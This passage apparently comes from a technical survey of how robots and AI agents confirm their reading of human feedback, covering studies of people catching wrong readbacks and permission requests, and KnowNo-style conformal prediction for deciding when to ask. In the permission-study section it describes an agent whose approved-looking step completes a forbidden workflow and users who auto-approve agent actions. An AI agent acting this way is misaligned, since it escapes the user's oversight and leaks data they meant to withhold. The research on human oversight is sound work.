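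Implicit confirmation saves a little time, but it mainly saves the user effort, since she doesn't have to respond when the reading is right. However, it also treats silence as approval. If the robot has misread her and she misses the readback because she is on the phone, explicit confirmation leaves the robot unchanged, while implicit confirmation lets it learn the misreading. That may be acceptable for a small change that lasts until the cup reaches the table, but it is a poor default for a note that a system like DROC will store and reuse. Both kinds also depend on her noticing that a readback is wrong, and people often approve things without checking them closely.

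## How often people notice a wrong readback

When the robot says "I'll keep the cup farther from you", the user has to remember that she meant the laptop, notice the difference and object. Two rates describe how well people do this. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong readbacks the user rejects, and the false rejection rate, f, is the share of correct ones she rejects. Neither rate means much without the other, since a user who rejects every readback catches all the wrong ones but also rejects all the correct ones.

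If the language model misreads a share p of all remarks, the share of misreadings among the readings that the robot learns is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose the model misreads 10 out of 100 remarks, and the user catches half of the wrong readbacks but also rejects a tenth of the correct ones. The robot then learns from 5 misreadings and 81 correct readings, so about 6 percent of what it learns is wrong, compared with 10 percent if the user checked nothing.

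An approval rate doesn't show how often people notice wrong readbacks. Participants in the VAL study approved 97 percent of GPT-4's matches, which could mean that GPT-4 was nearly always right or that people approved matches without checking them. To measure detection, researchers have to know which readbacks are wrong, usually because they planted the errors themselves. Robot studies often measure something else, such as user satisfaction. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), for example, ten people used a language model to refine a robot's cleaning plan and rated how well each change matched their request. Users can be satisfied with a plan even when it has a fault they haven't noticed.

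### Checking a robot's rules

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) did use cases with known answers. It tested whether people can validate rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what an agent must do and when, such as "reach the flag within 30 steps". Each of the 62 participants judged 30 cases from a grid-based game of capture the flag, and correct answers earned more money. In each case, participants saw a starting position and a set of rules for the blue team. They then chose one of three answers: the rules were valid, meaning every path they allowed would win; some allowed path would lose; or no path could satisfy the rules.

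On average, participants judged 13.6 of the 30 rule sets correctly, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33 percent. Answering "valid" every time would have given about 50 percent, more than the participants' average, because half of the rule sets were valid.

People judged the rules valid more often than not, even when the rules allowed a losing path. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, and suspect that some participants stopped looking once they found one winning path. In a readback, this bias would lead people to approve misreadings.

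Each set of rules appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. People preferred the English, but neither the format nor the length or nesting of the rules made a significant difference to their accuracy, though all the sets were fairly short. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were about equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong. A system therefore gains little by asking users how confident they are in an approval.

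Participants had to consider every path the rules allowed. That is closer to reading a reward function and predicting what the arm will do in any room than to checking a sentence about a coffee cup, so the 45 percent doesn't predict how people would do with such a sentence. The result does undermine the hope that translating a reward function into plain English makes the reward easy to check.

People may find it easier to judge a single case. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), people trained in a related logic decided whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that these participants succeeded more often than those in their own experiment, but again had more trouble with sequences that broke the formula. The two success rates are only loosely comparable, because the 2022 participants had training and only two answers to choose from.

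### Approving an agent's next step

AI agents that send files and messages for a user often ask permission first, and the user has to judge the request much as she would a readback. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for such requests in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

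The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four screens. Each person made 12 decisions about prepared scenarios, half of which called for a refusal. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the measured rates, assuming a robot whose language model misreads 10 remarks in 100.

| What the screen showed | Wrong requests caught | Correct requests refused | Median time | Misreadings learned, of 10 | Correct readings rejected, of 90 |
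|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 4.3 | 9.0 |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 3.3 | 11.3 |
| The same facts, plus a sentence stating the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 2.4 | 12.8 |

With only a short description, people caught fewer than half of the bad requests. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. The benefit of the final step, from the log to the sentence about consequences, is less certain. After adjustment, this step cut wrong approvals by 7.9 points, but the 95 percent credible interval runs from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis and call it exploratory.

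False refusals rose with each richer screen, and at a realistic misreading rate they would outnumber the misreadings caught. The user would reject 4.5 misreadings and 7.5 correct readings with the short description, and 7.6 misreadings and 12.8 correct readings with the best screen. In both cases about five in eight rejections would be mistaken, so a system shouldn't treat "no" as proof that the language model misread her. It could show her the reading again next to her original words before discarding it.

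These rates may well be too high for a home robot. People have good reason to stay alert when half the requests they see are bad, and less reason when a robot is usually right. People also took over 30 seconds per decision with the better screens, which is fine for a rule the robot will store but too slow while its arm is moving.

### When nobody asks "Is that right?"

People noticed the error far less often in an experiment that gave them a false account of a choice they had just made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers and pick the better one, the kind of judgment that developers use to train language models. On four of the 20 trials, less than a second after choosing, people saw the answer they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice.

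People objected in 9 percent of the 200 false trials, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. Some then praised the answer they had rejected. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

Wu counted a detection only when a participant wrote in the justification that the answer was the wrong one. The page had no reject button and didn't ask people to confirm their choice. This resembles implicit confirmation, so the result is a warning about that design. People might have objected more often if asked directly, "Is that right?", but the experiment didn't test this. Most of the swaps passed without complaint, though about 40 percent of participants showed some sign of awareness at least once.

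How much people care probably matters too. The participants were reading unfamiliar chatbot answers on subjects they had no stake in. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people noticed 13 percent of swaps when choosing between photographs of faces, but 33 to 50 percent when researchers reversed their answers to moral and political questions. A woman worried about her own laptop is likely to be closer to the second group, but even that group missed at least half of the reversals.

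### Controllers and pilots

Air traffic control is the best-measured case of routine readback. A controller gives an instruction, the pilot repeats it, and the controller listens for mistakes. As in the coffee scene, the person who gave the instruction checks the readback.

*An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) examined 48 hours of recordings from eight American facilities. It found 81 readback errors among 9,409 clearances, just under 1 percent. Controllers failed to correct 32 of the errors, so they caught about 60 percent.

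Controllers missed 16 of 29 wrong headings and 5 of 10 wrong speeds, but only 5 of 21 wrong radio frequencies and 3 of 14 wrong altitudes. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that errors in frequencies and altitudes are easier to notice because controllers routinely assign the same values, so a wrong one stands out. One controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and slow to a speed of 210, and missed the error when the pilot read back a speed of 310 and a heading of 210. The misreading of "Not so close!" likewise attaches a sensible value to the wrong quantity.

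Other studies give very different figures. A later study, cited by Chen, Kopald and colleagues in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (2017), found errors in 6 percent of readbacks and reported that controllers left 92 percent of those errors uncorrected. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) cites estimates ranging from one communication in a hundred to one in sixteen. Researchers have to decide what counts as an error, and differences in how they do so may explain much of the gap. In 150 exchanges at Kennedy airport in New York, Chen and colleagues found that pilots often reordered an instruction or dropped part of it without any correction from the controller. One pilot left out a right turn, perhaps harmlessly, since the turn was the obvious way to the runway. A study that counts such omissions as errors will find more errors, and more that controllers seem to have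 missed.

*SCOPE* (2026), which uses a language model to monitor readbacks, gives examples of a wrong readback and an acceptable one. A pilot who turned "heading 330" into "30" made an error, while another who shortened "cleared straight-in ILS approach" to "ILS approach" did not. A home user must also decide which differences matter when the robot's wording differs from hers. If she objects to every difference, she'll reject many correct readings, and if she ignores small ones, she may miss that the robot named a different object.

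### What carries over to a home user

Controllers are trained to listen for mistakes but still missed about 40 percent of them in the 1996 recordings. Cardosi and colleagues warn that this is hard to do alongside other duties, and a person cooking dinner beside a robot is busy too. Pilots also gave a full readback of only 60 percent of clearances, and a controller cannot correct an item that the pilot leaves out. Likewise, if the robot says "farther from the laptop" but has learned a rule about all electronics, the user has no chance to object to the wider scope.

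The effect of long messages applies less well to robots. Pilots made errors in 0.7 percent of readbacks when the clearance had one piece of information and in 3.6 percent when it had five, probably because longer clearances are harder to remember. A robot has the whole transcript, so it needn't forget any item, although a person listening to its readback might.

Most missed readback errors in aviation also do no harm. Chen and colleagues estimate that airport towers have about one runway incursion, meaning an unauthorised aircraft on a runway, for every 163,000 uncorrected readback errors. The pilot may have understood the instruction but misspoken, and controllers keep watching the aircraft. But when a robot's readback comes from the model's actual output and accurately describes a wrong reading, the robot will learn that reading as soon as the user approves it.

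The biggest difference is that a controller knows exactly what the clearance was. The coffee user knows she meant the laptop, but she may never have had a distance in mind. If the robot proposes to keep the cup at least 40 centimetres away, she has nothing to compare the number with and may accept it because it sounds reasonable. A readback is therefore better for checking the object and direction of a change than its size, which she can judge more easily by watching the arm.

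Her approval may even change what she wants. Wu cites experiments in which people who received false feedback about which face they had chosen went on to show the false preference in later choices. If something similar happens with robots, a user who accepts the wrong readback "farther from you" may start asking for more space around herself, which would seem to confirm the misreading.

### Why people approve wrong readings

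Saying "yes" is easier than saying "no" because it lets the task continue, while "no" requires the user to work out what is wrong. Siu and colleagues connect their participants' bias with older findings that people take longer to process negative statements and tend to avoid the effort. They suggest showing users several specifications and asking which one is valid. For the coffee robot, the question would become "Farther from you, or farther from the laptop?", which a reflexive "yes" doesn't answer. Siu and colleagues did not test this idea, and none of the other experiments here compared a choice between readings with a request for approval. The choice would also fail if the user meant neither option.

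Repeatedly confirming correct readbacks makes agreement a habit. A person who corrects a robot five times a day, and is misread one time in ten, hears a wrong readback only about every other day. Evidence from software agents suggests that people may then stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents' handling of files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. A robot that stops reading back after twenty approvals in a row could therefore be relying on approvals from a user who had already stopped listening.

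None of these studies measured whether people catch more errors when they are asked less often, which is the obvious remedy. Commercial agents often have a language model review the actions instead. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises this because users may have little or no control over the reviewer. For a robot, it would also mean using one language model to check another's reading of the feedback without asking the person who knows what she meant.

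Even an attentive user can't catch a misreading from vague wording such as "Okay, I won't bring it so close", because it fits both readings. Some experimental evidence suggests that more exact wording helps. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people caught more bad requests when they saw the exact details of an action rather than a short description, though only 20 people saw each screen, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The benefit may also be limited, since exact rules in English were no easier to judge than formulas in the capture-the-flag results.

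Examples can help people distinguish between interpretations that a sentence leaves unclear. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a system that learns a formal rule by asking its teacher to label possible executions as acceptable or not, so the teacher never has to read the formula. The demonstration with a delivery robot used a simulated teacher, so it didn't measure how often people notice errors. The closest human evidence is the experiment by Habibian and colleagues with pairs of paths, which did not test a confident misreading.

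The last difficulty is that a consequence may not appear in the scene on display. Hossain and colleagues tested a remedy for this, the sentence about combined effects, but its gain was uncertain, as described above. The sentence showed no advantage when the violation depended on a link across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the sentence and 7 of 30 with the log.

Simulation shows consequences, but usually only in the scene the user chose. *RoboCritics* (2026) describes an interface that plays a language model's robot program in simulation and adds automatic critics for collisions, joint speed, pinch points and similar hazards. These critics can flag a dangerous movement, but a program that carries the cup smoothly past the wrong object could pass all of them. Siu and colleagues suggest showing example executions beside the rules, which is another suggestion they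 did not test. The choice of examples would matter a great deal. When the phone lay beside the laptop in the FLEX sequence, the path around one also went around the other. The user could have watched the arm closely and still approved a reading that left out the phone.

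## How KnowNo uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask

People may stop checking readbacks that are nearly always right, so it could help to ask only about the doubtful ones. That requires a reliable measure of doubt, which GPT-4o's untested confidence numbers in QuickLAP don't provide.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can use a model's confidence scores without assuming they are accurate. It sets a threshold based on how much confidence the model gave the right answer in past cases where that answer is known. In a new case, the system keeps every answer that reaches the threshold. It goes ahead if one answer is left and asks for help if several are.

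Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built this method into KnowNo, a system for robots whose plans come from a language model. In one example, a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The robot should ask which bowl the user means, because the wrong choice could start a fire.

KnowNo calibrated the choice among the robot's possible next actions, such as picking up the plastic bowl, rather than among readings of feedback used for learning. The user's answer affects only the current task. The arithmetic is the same for readings of feedback, so the coffee cup example works here too.

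### Turning a request into a multiple-choice question

KnowNo prompts the language model twice. The first prompt describes the scene, gives the user's instruction and shows a few examples from other scenes. The model replies with four possible next steps that differ in meaning. A program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles all five and labels them A to E.

The second prompt asks the model to identify the correct option with a single letter. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a short piece of text such as a word or a letter. KnowNo uses the probabilities of the five letters as the model's confidence in the five options.

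KnowNo has the model score the letter that labels each option instead of the whole sentence. Scoring whole sentences would be simpler, but it favors short ones, because a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. "Pick up the Coke" would tend to beat "Pick up the Coke and put it in the top drawer" just by being shorter. Ren and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation. When the instructions were vague about numbers, as in "a few blocks", the options varied a lot in length. With whole-sentence scores, the robot asked for help every time and kept 4.06 options on average. With letters, it asked 79 percent of the time and kept 2.17. When the options were of similar length, the gap was smaller, and the robot asked 32 percent of the time with whole-sentence scores and 18 percent with letters.

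The model can put its confidence in the fifth option when all four of its suggestions are poor. If the user picks that option, she says what she wants instead. For feedback, the option would cover cases where the robot's reward has no feature for what she cares about.

### Setting the threshold

To calibrate KnowNo, developers collect N scenes and instructions of the kind the robot will meet, run both prompts on each, and mark the right option. Each case gets a score:

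score = 1 − the model's confidence in the right option

A high score means the model gave the right answer little confidence. The developers also choose an error level ε, the share of cases in which they will tolerate losing the right answer. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is q, the system keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. The options it keeps are the prediction set.

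Suppose, using invented numbers, that the coffee robot's developers have 19 past remarks, know what the speaker meant by each, and accept an error level of 10 percent. They multiply 20, one more than the number of remarks, by 0.9 to get 18, so they take the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.72 and the user now says "Not so close!", the system keeps every reading of the remark with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.72, or 0.28.

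| Reading | Confidence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup farther from the laptop | 0.55 | Yes |
| Keep the cup farther from the user | 0.30 | Yes |
| Move the cup more slowly | 0.10 | No |
| A reading not listed here | 0.05 | No |

Two readings are left, so the robot asks, "Farther from the laptop, or farther from you?" Siu and colleagues suggested this kind of question as a remedy for reflexive approval. The user meant the laptop, which was already the model's first choice, so the question makes no difference here. If the model had been more confident in the other reading, the question would have prevented the misreading.

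Even when the model is confident in one reading, the robot asks for help unless the confidence in every other reading is low enough to discard it. The robot accepts a reading with a confidence of 0.60 if no other reading reaches 0.28, but it asks about one with 0.65 if another has 0.30. If the model spreads its confidence evenly over five readings, each gets 0.20 and the rule discards them all, so the robot asks for help with no options to offer.

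The robot asks fewer questions when the developers accept a higher error level. At 20 percent, they would take the 16th smallest score. If that is 0.60, the threshold rises to 0.40, only the laptop reading remains, and the robot goes ahead. At 5 percent, they would take the largest of the 19 scores. At 4 percent, they would need a 20th score, which doesn't exist, so the system would have to keep every reading and ask every time. A strict target therefore requires more labelled cases.

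### Why the right answer is usually kept

Like the 19 old remarks, the new one has a score, but the system can't calculate it because it doesn't know what the user meant. If the new remark comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 lowest.

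When the new score is among the 18 lowest, at most 17 of the old scores lie below it, so it is no higher than the 18th lowest old score, 0.72. The model's confidence in the right reading is then at least 0.28, and the system keeps that reading. The prediction set therefore contains the right reading in at least 90 percent of cases. Statisticians call this share the coverage, and tied scores can only raise it.

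The argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It does not require the model's confidences to be accurate. If the model often assigns low confidence to the right answer, the calibration scores are high, the threshold drops, and the robot asks more questions.

Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, for example, favoured the letters D and E over A and B, a serious fault in a system that relies on letters. On a set of kitchen tasks with an 85 percent target, it still chose the right plan in 87 percent of cases, but it needed help in 86 percent. PaLM-2L, the Google model behind most of the KnowNo results, also chose the right plan in 87 percent of cases but needed help in only 67 percent.

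Better confidences make the sets smaller. If the confidences equal the true probabilities, no other method with the same coverage keeps fewer options on average. But fewer options doesn't always mean fewer questions, because the robot asks whenever a set has more than one option. Two sets with one and three options lead to one question, while two sets with two options each lead to two questions, even though the total number of options is the same. KnowNo minimises the number of options, and Ren and colleagues leave minimising the number of questions to future work.

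### From coverage to finished tasks

Human help extends the coverage guarantee from the sets to the robot's actions, so the robot does the right thing in at least 90 percent of cases. If the set contains only the right option, the robot carries it out. If it also contains other options, the person picks the right one. The robot fails only when the right option is missing, which happens in at most 10 percent of cases. This assumes that the person never picks wrongly and that the robot can physically carry out the chosen option.

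When the prediction set leaves out the correct reading, the robot can fail in two ways. If the coffee robot asks "Farther from you, or slower?", the user realises that it has misunderstood and can stop it before it learns anything. If the only reading left is "farther from you", the robot learns the misreading without asking. The 90 percent guarantee doesn't limit how many of the errors are of this second, silent kind. Suppose the robot goes ahead without asking in 60 cases out of 100, and all 10 errors fall among those. One in six of its unasked readings would then be wrong, even though coverage is still 90 percent.

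An unclear request doesn't always lead to a question, either. In one of the kitchen scenes, the user said "Put the soda in the drawer", with a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and two drawers below it. PaLM-2L's set contained only one plan, to put the Coke in the top drawer. The user wanted that, but hadn't specified which soda or which drawer. Ren and colleagues attributed this to the model's bias toward top drawers. A model with a similar bias toward protecting people could reduce "Not so close!" to one reading, so the robot wouldn't ask what the user meant.

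### One calibration set for many tasks

The 90 percent figure is an average over new cases and over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected, but in practice they collect only one. If their 19 remarks happen to be easy, the scores will be too low and the threshold too high, and the robot will discard right answers too often for as long as it uses that threshold.

For a given calibration set, the real coverage is a fixed number that the developers don't know. Across possible sets, it follows a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With N cases and an error level of ε, the distribution's parameters are N + 1 − v and v, where v is (N + 1)ε rounded down. With 19 cases and a 10 percent error level, the parameters are 18 and 2. Average coverage is then 90 percent, but about one set in ten gives less than 81 percent, and about one in a hundred gives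 less than 70. With 400 cases and the same error level, only one set in a hundred gives less than about 86 percent.

KnowNo uses this distribution to build in a safety margin. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases and accepted a 1 percent chance of drawing a set that would make the robot miss their target. To keep the chance that low, they calibrated at a stricter error level than the target itself. By the Beta formula, an 85 percent target requires calibrating for an error rate of about 11 percent instead of 15. The robot asks somewhat more often as a result, but the developers can reuse the same 400 cases for new tasks.

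### Tasks with several steps

A robot that sorts three toys makes three choices. If the developers calibrated each choice at 90 percent and the errors were independent, all three sets would contain the right option in only 73 percent of trials. The choices also depend on one another, because what the robot does at the first step affects what it sees at the second. The argument about equally likely positions doesn't hold for such linked cases.

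KnowNo therefore treats a whole trial as one case. During calibration, a person marks the right option at every step, and the trial's confidence is the lowest that any of those options received. If they received 0.80, 0.35 and 0.60, the trial's confidence is 0.35 and its score is 0.65. Separate trials are exchangeable even though the steps within them aren't, so the developers can find the threshold as before.

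At run time, the robot has to choose its first step before it has seen the third. It can still apply the threshold to each step as it comes, and the guarantee covers the whole trial, because the lowest of the three confidences reaches the threshold exactly when all three do.

The calibration trials assume that every earlier step went right. If the help is accurate, this is also true of a real trial until a set first lacks the right option, at which point the trial already counts as a failure. This method makes the robot ask more questions because the lowest confidence in a trial is lower than a typical one, so the threshold falls and more options stay in the set at every step.

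Sometimes several options are acceptable, as when a user asks for a soda and would be happy with a Coke or a Sprite. KnowNo then calibrates on the acceptable option the model is most confident in. For tasks with several steps, the robot lists its options in order of confidence, and the guarantee holds only if the person chooses the first acceptable one.

### KnowNo on simulated and real robots

The experiments date from 2023 and used the language model PaLM-2L, which newer models have since overtaken. The help rates are therefore out of date, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

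The main baseline, Simple Set, uses the same confidences without calibration. It adds options in descending order of confidence until their total passes the target. For the coffee cup at 90 percent, the first two options total only 0.85 (0.55 plus 0.30), so it would add the third, at 0.10, and ask about the cup's speed as well. Another baseline estimated confidence from repeated runs with different example prompts. Prompt Set had the model write out the plausible options, Binary had it write "Certain" or "Uncertain", and No Help always took the top option.

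In the first experiment, a simulated arm moved blocks and bowls on a table. The instructions were vague about an object's name ("the receptacle"), number or position ("next to the green bowl", when the user had one side in mind). Ren and colleagues ran 200 trials for each method and kind of vagueness, with a target of 85 percent. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. Prompt Set finished only 35 percent of the tasks with vague positions. Binary did well at some success levels, but developers can't adjust its error rate, and it gives the user no options to choose from.

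How often KnowNo asked for help depended heavily on the wording. It needed help in 18 percent of trials when only the names were vague, 69 percent when positions were vague and 79 percent when numbers were. Feedback such as "Not so close!" may also lead to frequent requests for help because it is vague about distance. When Ren and colleagues varied the target success level, KnowNo needed up to 24 percent less help than Simple Set at some levels.

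Two further experiments used real robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to the tastes of a simulated person who liked healthy food. The prompt gave only some of these tastes, so the robot had to guess the rest or ask questions such as "Do you like peanut butter or not?" In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored and threw away items. In one instruction, the user mentioned an apple and a bottle of water, then said, "it is rotten. Can you dispose of it?" The target was 75 percent for sorting and 85 percent for the kitchen.

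| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Options kept | Help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting, No Help | 41% | 38% | – | None |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% of trials |
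| Kitchen, No Help | 62% | 51% | – | None |

Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set in simulation so that its planning success matched KnowNo's. At that level of success, KnowNo needed help less often, by 14 percentage points of steps in sorting and 14 points of trials in the kitchen. Without this tuning, Simple Set was far too cautious and asked for help at 87 percent of steps when set to 75 percent on the sorting task.

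Asking questions with KnowNo raised the share of correct sorting plans from 41 to 76 percent, but the user had to answer at least one question in 46 of the 50 trials. If each trial had three steps, the user answered about 1.7 questions per trial to have three toys put on plates. With only 50 trials, the success rate has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the result is consistent with the 75 percent target but doesn't closely confirm it. In the kitchen, most of the gap between correct plans and completed tasks came from failures in the robot's movements, which succeeded about 86 percent of the time.

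### Calibrating readings instead of actions

To use KnowNo for feedback, developers would first have to replace the actions on its list with readings of the feedback, each a possible change to the reward, such as more weight on clearance from the laptop. Each option should make the robot do something different. In the coffee example, shifting the same weight by 0.9 or 1.0 leads to the same path, so listing both would split the model's confidence and prompt a pointless question. Developers could group sizes into "a little" and "a lot", or calibrate only the object and direction of the change and let the user judge the size by watching the arm.

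Labels for what a remark means are harder to get than labels for the right next step. A bystander can often tell which step is right, but only the speaker knows what she meant by "Not so close!" If an engineer labels the remark, the guarantee will cover agreement with the engineer's interpretation.

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with written robot instructions in *ConformalNL2LTL*. One instruction told the robot to stay out of a certain region until it had reached street 4, "while" delivering an item from a house to an office. This could mean that the robot may make the delivery at any time, or only after it reaches street 4. The researchers chose the first meaning and counted the second as an error. They point out that translation performance may suffer if users at deployment read such sentences differently from the people who labelled the calibration data.

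Labelling also takes time. Ren and colleagues report that 400 examples took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for multi-step ones, or roughly 14 and 36 seconds each. Developers can label this quickly when they invent the scenarios and so know the right answers. Ren and colleagues imagine that a home robot would collect its examples from its owner, who would say what she wanted each time. If she corrects the robot five times a day, 400 examples take 80 days, and until then the robot has no calibrated threshold for her. Developers could start with remarks from other households, if people there mean the same things by the same words.

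KnowNo needs the probabilities of the five letters, which aren't available from some commercial models. Sundarsingh and colleagues instead put each question to GPT-4o ten times and use the share of runs that give a particular answer as the confidence in that answer. They merge answers with the same meaning, such as "car" and "vehicle", before counting.

Their system comes close to calibrated reading. It translates an instruction into linear temporal logic, a formal language for tasks, by choosing one symbol at a time. It calibrates on whole formulas, scoring each by its lowest confidence, as KnowNo does with trials. When several symbols remain possible, it asks a second model, DeepSeek v3, the same question and keeps only the symbols that both models support. If more than one is left, it asks the user.

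At a 95 percent target, GPT-4o alone needed the user's help with 30 percent of the formulas and translated 95.3 percent correctly. With the second model, it needed no help and translated 94.4 percent correctly. At a 99 percent target, the second model cut the share of formulas that needed help from 36.5 to 4 percent. This is far less help than KnowNo needed, but most of the instructions, such as "Never pick up crate 8", were much clearer than "Not so close!" A second model also has no more access to the user's intentions than the first.

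Remarks from real users are harder to interpret. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024) calibrated predictions of what chatbot users want, using classifiers based on BERT, a language model from 2018. If the prediction set contains one request, the chatbot handles it. If it contains a few, a language model turns them into a question for the user. If it contains more than about seven, the chatbot asks the user to rephrase.

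On a public data set with 77 possible requests and a 97 percent target, the prediction set contained a single request 73 percent of the time. On real Dutch banking messages with 61 possible requests, this happened only 25 percent of the time, even with a lower target of 90 percent. The system's clarification questions offered about 3.5 options on average, and it rejected 11 percent of the messages as too ambiguous. A robot that hears remarks from people at home may have to ask this often or accept a higher error level.

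These systems calibrate their interpretation of what a person says, but they act on it once and don't learn from it. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), people stop a robot when its motion becomes unsafe, and the system uses those stops to learn a warning signal that flags a chosen share of future errors. But a stop signal contains no words for a language model to misread. Two successors to KnowNo, *Introspective Planning* (2024) and *CoFineLLM* (2025), still calibrate the robot's next step. None of this work calibrates a language model's reading of a correction before a robot learns from it, though other work may.

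### Learning from a reading or leaving it out

An error also lasts longer when a robot is learning from corrections. When KnowNo picks the wrong bowl, one task fails, but a misread correction stays in the reward the robot learns. At 90 percent coverage and five corrections a day, the robot could pick up a misreading every other day. Developers could treat each day's corrections as one sequence and calibrate on the lowest confidence in each sequence, as KnowNo does for multi-step tasks. At least 90 percent of days would then pass without the system missing a correct reading. But each calibration case would be a whole day, so collecting 400 cases from one household would take more than a year.

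A robot doesn't have to learn from every remark; it can keep its old weights and carry on. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calibrates this decision for formulas that a language model writes from instructions. The system either accepts the model's single formula or withholds it. The guarantee limits how often the system accepts a wrong formula, which a coverage guarantee doesn't do.

The system gives each formula a suspicion score, the average of two measures. One is how poorly the formula matches the instruction after a model translates it back into English, and the other is how much five repeated translations disagree. On n calibration cases, the researchers raise the threshold, accepting more and more suspicious formulas, for as long as

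(wrong formulas accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the error budget. For the coffee robot, with 19 cases and a budget of 10 percent, the threshold could let through one wrong reading but not two.

In one test, GPT-5.2 translated instructions into signal temporal logic and got nearly half of them wrong. Wang and colleagues set six limits on how often a wrong formula could be accepted and tested each limit at three levels of difficulty. Their method stayed within the limit, or within its margin of error, in all 18 settings. The usual coverage rule, applied to the same scores, exceeded the limit in 13 of them. On the easiest instructions with a 10 percent limit, the coverage rule accepted a wrong formula in 33 percent of cases, and their method did so in 7 percent.

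The guarantee limits errors as a share of all instructions, not of the accepted ones. With the limit set at 10 percent, the system accepted about 35 percent of the formulas. If errors reached that limit, 10 of every 35 accepted formulas would be wrong, or nearly three in ten. That is better than one in two, but a household robot that learned from such readings would still learn many wrong things.

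Wang and colleagues' system also withheld about 65 percent of the formulas, and a person would soon give up if their corrections had no effect that often. A feedback system could instead ask the person about the withheld cases, using a KnowNo prediction set to word the question. Wang and colleagues' system doesn't ask questions, so their results don't show how many of those cases asking would resolve.

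## What the KnowNo guarantee leaves out and how later methods respond

KnowNo's guarantee limits how often the robot errs, but not how many of those errors it makes without asking for help. A person who lives with the robot therefore can't use the guarantee to judge how far to trust it when it doesn't ask. In the kitchen experiment, Ren and colleagues allowed errors in 15 percent of cases, and the robot needed help in 67 percent and acted without asking in the other 33. If it made every permitted error without asking, about 45 percent of its unasked choices would be wrong. The robot actually had the right plan in 87 percent of cases, which lowers the worst case to 13 in 33, or 39 percent.

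More generally, if the robot chooses without asking in a share s of cases and the permitted error level is ε, up to ε/s of those choices can be wrong. Lowering ε doesn't necessarily reduce this fraction, because the robot then asks more often and s shrinks too.

*Introspective Planning* reports another test of KnowNo, with 200 household tasks, GPT-4 Turbo (an OpenAI model from 2023) and an 85 percent target. When KnowNo chose without asking, 35.3 percent of its choices were wrong or overconfident, a measure called the "overstep rate". Some of these choices were probably lucky guesses. In a similar test, a method called Auto-CoT missed the user's intent in only 6 of 200 tasks, but its overstep rate works out at about 11 tasks. The 35.3 percent is therefore not a pure error rate, but it does suggest that the worst case is a practical concern.

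### Reasoning from past cases

*Introspective Planning* gives the language model worked examples to reason from. For each of 400 tasks, people mark the valid options, and the model writes an explanation of why they are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the system retrieves the three explanations whose instructions resemble it most and adds them to the prompt. The model then lists possible actions and reasons about which ones fit. In one version the model writes out its choice directly, while in the other the system applies a conformal threshold to the model's confidences, as KnowNo does, and so keeps the guarantee.

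| Result with GPT-4 Turbo | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, no guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action among the options kept | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Help rate | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Clear instructions that led to a question | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
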